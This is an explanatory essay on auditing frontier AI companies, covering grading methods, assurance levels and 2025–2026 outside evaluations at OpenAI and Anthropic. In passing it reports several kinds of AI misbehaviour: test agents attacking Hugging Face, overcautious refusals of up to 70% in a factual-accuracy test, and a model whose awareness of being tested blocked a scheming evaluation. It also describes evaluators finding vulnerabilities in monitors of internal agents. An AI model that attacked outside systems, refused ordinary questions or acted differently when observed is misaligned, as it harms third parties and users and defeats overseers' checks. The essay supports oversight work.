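The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* grade the audit rather than the company's safety. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for developers of advanced AI. At AAL-2, auditors have more access to non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company. The paper recommends that companies at the forefront adopt AAL-2 soon.

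At the highest level, AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the proposal, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Two assessors would probably agree more often on an assurance level than on a safety grade, because the level depends largely on facts that an access log can show, such as which documents the auditors saw and whom they interviewed. But a hurried reader might think that a company audited at AAL-2 is safer than one audited at AAL-1. The higher level makes the audit's findings more credible, and those findings could include serious failures.

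Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, has proposed a design in which assessors verify or falsify each safety claim. OpenAI disclosed in the survey that external testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". If it had claimed that external testing finished before staff began to use the model widely, an assessor could have falsified the claim by comparing two dates, and a second assessor with the same records would almost certainly have agreed.

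Claims like "our safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level" are much harder to verify, because someone has to decide what is acceptable. A company could also claim only what it knows it can support and leave out the subject that matters most. *Frontier AI Auditing* partly deals with this by having auditors examine companies against regulations and industry practice as well as their own claims.

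| Form of verdict | What it describes | What a second assessor would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single letter grade | Overall quality of a company's practices | The same evidence, weights and view of the risk | Combines many judgements and hides disagreement |
| AI Assurance Level | How much confidence an audit supports | A record of the auditors' access and checks | Readers may take it for a safety grade |
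| Claim-by-claim verdict | Whether particular statements are true | The records behind each claim | Depends on which claims come up for testing |

A report could combine these forms by listing the claims that the assessors verified, falsified or could not settle, giving the assurance level, and adding a letter grade for readers who want one. The grade would then be the least important part, and anyone who disputed it could argue about a particular claim.

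### Whether present methods can support grades

The main argument for grades is that they let people compare companies without reading a 100-page report. The Future of Life Institute wants the comparison to create "reputational pressure", because commercial competition can reward companies for neglecting safety. Alaga and colleagues add that regulators may one day have to judge safety frameworks and should practise now. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist then on the panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), argued in it that such evaluations help hold companies to their commitments and encourage competitors to adopt better practices.

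The record of this pressure is mixed so far. Meta ignored the December survey, answered the next one, and moved from sixth place to fourth. But xAI stopped answering, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause while the institute was grading them. All of these companies also faced other pressures, so these events don't establish what effect the grades had.

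The case against grades is strongest when they are used to describe the safety of an AI system. UK AISI considers the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, although it values them as a check on companies' claims. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues that there is only weak evidence for the reliability of alignment assessments, which test whether a model has harmful aims or tendencies that its developers did not intend. Assessors can show reliability by checking whether the model could fool the tests, or by planting bad behaviour in similar models and seeing whether the tests catch it, but according to the post neither method currently gives strong support.

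If no one knows whether a test would catch a deceptive model, seven experts could agree that its results are reassuring and all be wrong. Grades for company practices are easier to support because assessors can observe much of the evidence. For example, they can check whether a company has a whistleblowing policy and read it. The AI Safety Index uses both sorts of evidence, so its grades for governance probably deserve more confidence than its grades for existential safety, which depend on the panellists' views of whether a plan for a future technology would work.

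### Making a grade easier to defend

The most useful step would be to have a second panel grade the same evidence without seeing the first panel's grades. The uncertainty of the resulting kappa depends on the number of cases. A common approximation for its standard error is

√(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / (n × (1 − chance agreement)²))

where n is the number of cases. With 80% observed agreement and 68% chance agreement, as in the earlier example, ten cases give a standard error of about 0.4. A kappa of 0.375 from so few cases could reflect anything from no agreement beyond chance to almost perfect agreement. If two panels each gave the Network's ten members a single grade, the comparison would tell them almost nothing.

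Grading by criterion provides more information. If the panels graded each of the ten members on 20 criteria, the 200 pairs of grades would reduce the standard error to about 0.09. The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because grades for the same institute are correlated. The panels could also see which criteria caused disagreement and rewrite them. The AI Safety Index already has 54 domain grades, so a second panel could produce a rough estimate of agreement without any new evidence.

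Regrading old evidence can separate changes in a company from changes in the panel. The institute could give its next panel the December 2025 evidence on one or two companies along with the new evidence. If the old evidence received a lower grade than before, the panel would have become stricter. Panellists would probably recognise a famous company from its old documents, so the test would not be fully blind, but it would be better than comparing averages from two different panels.

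Several improvements would take very little effort. Graders could publish the numerical score, the rounding rule and the spread of individual grades next to each letter. They could use "insufficient evidence" when a company has published nothing, and say separately whether it had a duty to publish. The reviewed company could correct factual errors before publication but not veto the grade, and the grader could publish the corrections.

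Grades should also expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, and that findings should state their assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold. A grade for a company's whistleblowing policy might remain valid until the company rewrites the policy. A grade for a particular model's tests should lapse when the company replaces the model, even if the next edition of the index is months away.

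## Outside assessors inside AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The AI Safety Index panel graded companies mostly on what they had published. Between the summer of 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let a small number of outsiders see unpublished material. In nearly every case, the company chose the assessor, set the scope and kept some control over the text, though the terms of that control varied.

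In 2025 the developer usually had most of the control over outside assessments. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI named the American and British AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers it had worked with. It gave assessors early versions of its o3 model and candidates for the final release. Assessors needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings before a release, and OpenAI had the final say over the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

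### Two rivals test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published results on 27 August. This is the closest AI developers have come to mutual evaluation. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Neither company hired the other, and each wrote its own report. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have blocked the tests.

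Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were good at following an operator's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted, but that they refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy. It also found them easier to trick into breaking their rules than o3 and o4-mini.

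American accountants banned reciprocal reviews like this one to prevent leniency, but Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, so each also had a reason to be harsh. Anthropic's praise for o3 went against its commercial interest, which makes it more credible than its criticism of GPT-4o. Each company used its own tests rather than common criteria, and neither graded the other.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, which were already public, so neither company depended much on the other's goodwill. But neither saw how the other trained its models or used them internally. Anthropic's tests also did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released about three weeks before the results came out.

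### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several risk reports setting out its arguments about how much danger its models pose, and has asked METR to review them. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on this private evidence. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it took no fee for this or any of its other risk assessments.

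In the same month, METR (2025) described a much narrower job for OpenAI. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to make it dangerous. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations. These rules would have excluded a three-month study, even if one had been needed.

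In February 2026, Apollo Research "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6, as listed in its *Scheming research*. According to Anthropic's system card, the model wrote so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much without many more experiments. Anthropic released the model despite this outcome, which is the "insufficient evidence" finding that some proposals for regulating evaluators recommend.

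METR published its own review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the same model on 12 March. Two weeks later, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and had found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications.

METR gave its harshest verdict on 8 May, on the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger that AI might automate AI research. METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI speeds up their work. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed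 up substantially before AI fully automated it.

Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic's risk report relied heavily on evidence that outsiders couldn't see, including the survey, so readers had to trust METR on some points. But any social scientist could assess METR's objections to the survey's design.

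In the accounting study by Lennox and Pittman, firms were more likely to change their reviewer after a bad opinion. Anthropic, by contrast, gave METR deeper access three months after METR published an unfavourable review. This is a single case, but it shows that an assessor can be invited back after such a review.

### A questionnaire and an approved post

On 19 May 2026 METR published a pilot "Frontier Risk Report" covering February and March. Part of its evidence came from a questionnaire that asked developers to respond to key claims about their models. A standard questionnaire makes it easier to compare developers and to see what each has changed since its last answers. But the answers are the companies' own statements, and an assessor without access to internal records can do little more than check them for consistency. The report also came out seven weeks after the period it covered.

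OpenAI updated its answers the following month, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without some of its safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it. Legal staff might reasonably check the post for secrets, but it is harder to see why an independent evaluation needs approval from staff who manage the company's reputation.

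### Two investigations inside OpenAI

That summer, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI's premises to test the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

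Researchers from METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers had agreed not to disclose independently where it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. They expected more transparency in future evaluations.

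The other investigation concerned an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked for an outside inquiry, according to Fortune (2026), and two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR carried it out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' working conditions in more detail than most auditors' reports do.

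OpenAI first invited the assessors for two days at the end of July. It asked them back on 5 and 6 August after they raised questions about how it had put its data together. They noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, and returned on 15 and 16 August to work with a fuller set.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. The researchers could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

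OpenAI gave the researchers office space, about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. That was about 72 transcripts per researcher per day on site, far more than anyone could read. The researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. According to Mother Jones, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models under investigation.

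METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It could publish the scope and general terms of the inquiry, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private report contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They stated on the first page that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

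OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response. They admitted in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They had worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this worry affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

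Assessors rarely admit so directly that the prospect of future access influences them. The motive was partly public-spirited, since the public learns less about a company that never lets outsiders in. Critics argued that a report written under these terms should not be called independent. The report is still valuable, and at 91 pages it is more than twice as long as OpenAI's own. The assessors did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope.

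### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The company named Accenture as a partner six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people who could follow decisions about models, speak directly to employees and check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work.

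Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole share went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion revenue. That amount would matter far more to Faculty, whose staff will write the findings. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

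In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The publicity may have contributed to this change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

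Six METR employees now have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, with roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the contents.

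Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for rivals, but may share it with internal approval if the stakes justify doing so. The team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. This protects Anthropic's secrets but also prevents those colleagues from checking the team's reasoning.

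Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR, which is at the top of three tiers of access the company is developing. Evaluators at the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those at the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio is at the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after the review, so even if Anthropic means well, SecureBio will be writing its findings while that decision is pending.

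In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners, who work for a regulator that can punish the bank if it hides something, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement.

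The embedded METR team does not appear to have published a report by late November 2026, so nobody can yet say how often Anthropic uses its right to redact or how often METR objects.

### METR's report on the pace of development

METR's best-known report on Anthropic came from a separate project that began before the embedded programme. Anthropic gave METR internal data and access to staff from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its findings on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI itself, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

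Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it saw at Anthropic: test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys, internal analyses and about 15 interviews. The interviews had a wide scope, agreed in advance, that excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR received made-up codenames for the unreleased models, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

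METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The best public evidence is an index combining scores on many tests, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, AI is adding about 80% of the old pace and other causes about 20%.

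Employees who used the best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this and had changed its mind several times as new data arrived.

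#### Redactions and disagreement

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only disclose that this evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it. Its researchers also disagreed to some extent, according to an Associated Press report carried by Scripps News. METR disclosed the disagreement, but readers cannot judge who had the better argument without the evidence.

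A second assessor using only public models could reasonably reach a different verdict. According to Mowshowitz, those models show a jump with one recent release, but the pace has arguably otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, so outsiders cannot repeat its calculation. The two figures are compatible, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval.

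METR also saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which let it compare them and conclude that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Six months earlier, METR had warned that Anthropic's argument might overlook this kind of acceleration.

Anthropic did not dispute the main finding. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had "complete independence" to reach them. Anthropic had asked for the work earlier in the year because it expected progress to speed up. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast. The finding therefore did not clearly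 hurt the company's commercial interests, though it alarmed people who worry about safety.

The acceleration may also cross a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the report, thought after reading it that Anthropic had already reached the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a company report within weeks that would address this, but none appears to have come out by late November. When it does, Anthropic will be assessing itself against its own threshold with evidence that it removed from METR's report.

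### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's pledge in September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

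| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves interviewees |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a broader study of monitoring still needs an agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
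| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments.

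Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, are the most detailed. Following the claim-by-claim design it had proposed, Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subversion (secretly working against their developers) and that models have not attempted it during internal use. A single clear case would disprove the claim about internal use. The claim that "strong evaluations" do not bring out subversion is harder to test, because somebody has to decide what counts as strong.

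OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule for conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot reveal what the engineer said.

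Goodfire's independence is the hardest to defend. Anthropic has invested in it, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion, but Goodfire refused. If so, OpenAI chose an assessor it had wanted to own. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, and it plans to publish some of what it learns. But its role looks more like technical help for OpenAI than an independent check.

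#### The comparison with employee-like access

Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves members of the assessors' teams. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

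Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made the same complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside researchers in the Hugging Face inquiry. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make employees more careful about what they tell Apollo. The three have a grievance against the company, but their description of the terms matches the published terms.

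OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing key safety claims. That may be true of the claims OpenAI chose, but it does not answer the objection that an employee can look beyond the assigned question and might notice a problem nobody thought to include.

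METR's six people at Anthropic have much broader access than any outside assessor at OpenAI. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, whereas OpenAI cannot redact Apollo's findings merely because they are unfavourable.

### Deeper access and dependence on the host

In several of these cases, deeper access changed what assessors concluded or how much they could conclude. The Hugging Face researchers got better data on each visit, METR revised its view of Anthropic's bottlenecks more than once, and only someone with both versions of the August risk report could compare them. An assessor who had stopped after two days or read only the public documents might have confidently published a wrong conclusion.

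The same access made the published evidence harder to check, because more of it was secret.

| Case | Access | Developer's power over the public text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic exchange, 2025 | Public models, fewer safeguards | None over the other company's report, as far as is known |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Model and its raw reasoning | Approval of the whole post |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, some staff | Redactions that assessors could not independently disclose |
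| Hugging Face inquiry, July to August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts | Redactions, mostly disclosed |
| METR on Anthropic's pace, August to October 2026 | Data on unreleased models, interviews | Broad redactions, disclosed |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Close to an employee's | Narrow redactions that METR can challenge |

The last row suggests that a developer can offer deep access without demanding the right to approve the text. These promises are untested, though, because Anthropic has not yet received a report from the embedded team that it would rather not see published.

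A third party could check some of the secret evidence. After METR's November report, Mowshowitz urged Congress to demand the full version. A less confrontational option would be to have a few cleared specialists, perhaps from AISI, check the public summary against the 100 pages, without repeating the 11 weeks of work. Their review would also give METR some protection, since a developer that removed a conclusion for bad reasons would have to explain itself to someone it had not hired.

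#### A few self-selected cases

These cases show that a developer can let competitors test its models and publish the results, give outsiders desks and internal data, and accept a review that rejects its reasoning. It is unclear from them how often any of this happens, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to take part and decided which questions to open to review. METR worked on most of the cases, so it is hard to tell whether good results came from the arrangements or from METR's habits and reputation.

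The number of cases is also small. If developers blocked 26% of reports, a random sample of ten engagements would still include no blocked reports about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The real cases are not a random sample, and outsiders would probably never hear of a blocked report.

Medical researchers faced a similar problem when companies published favourable drug trials and withheld others. They responded by registering each trial before it began, so that people could notice if the results never appeared. AI companies could similarly publish the assessor, questions, dates and editing terms at the start of each engagement. OpenAI has already done part of this for Apollo, which has promised two reports. If the work runs for four months from the November announcement, it will end around mid-March 2027.
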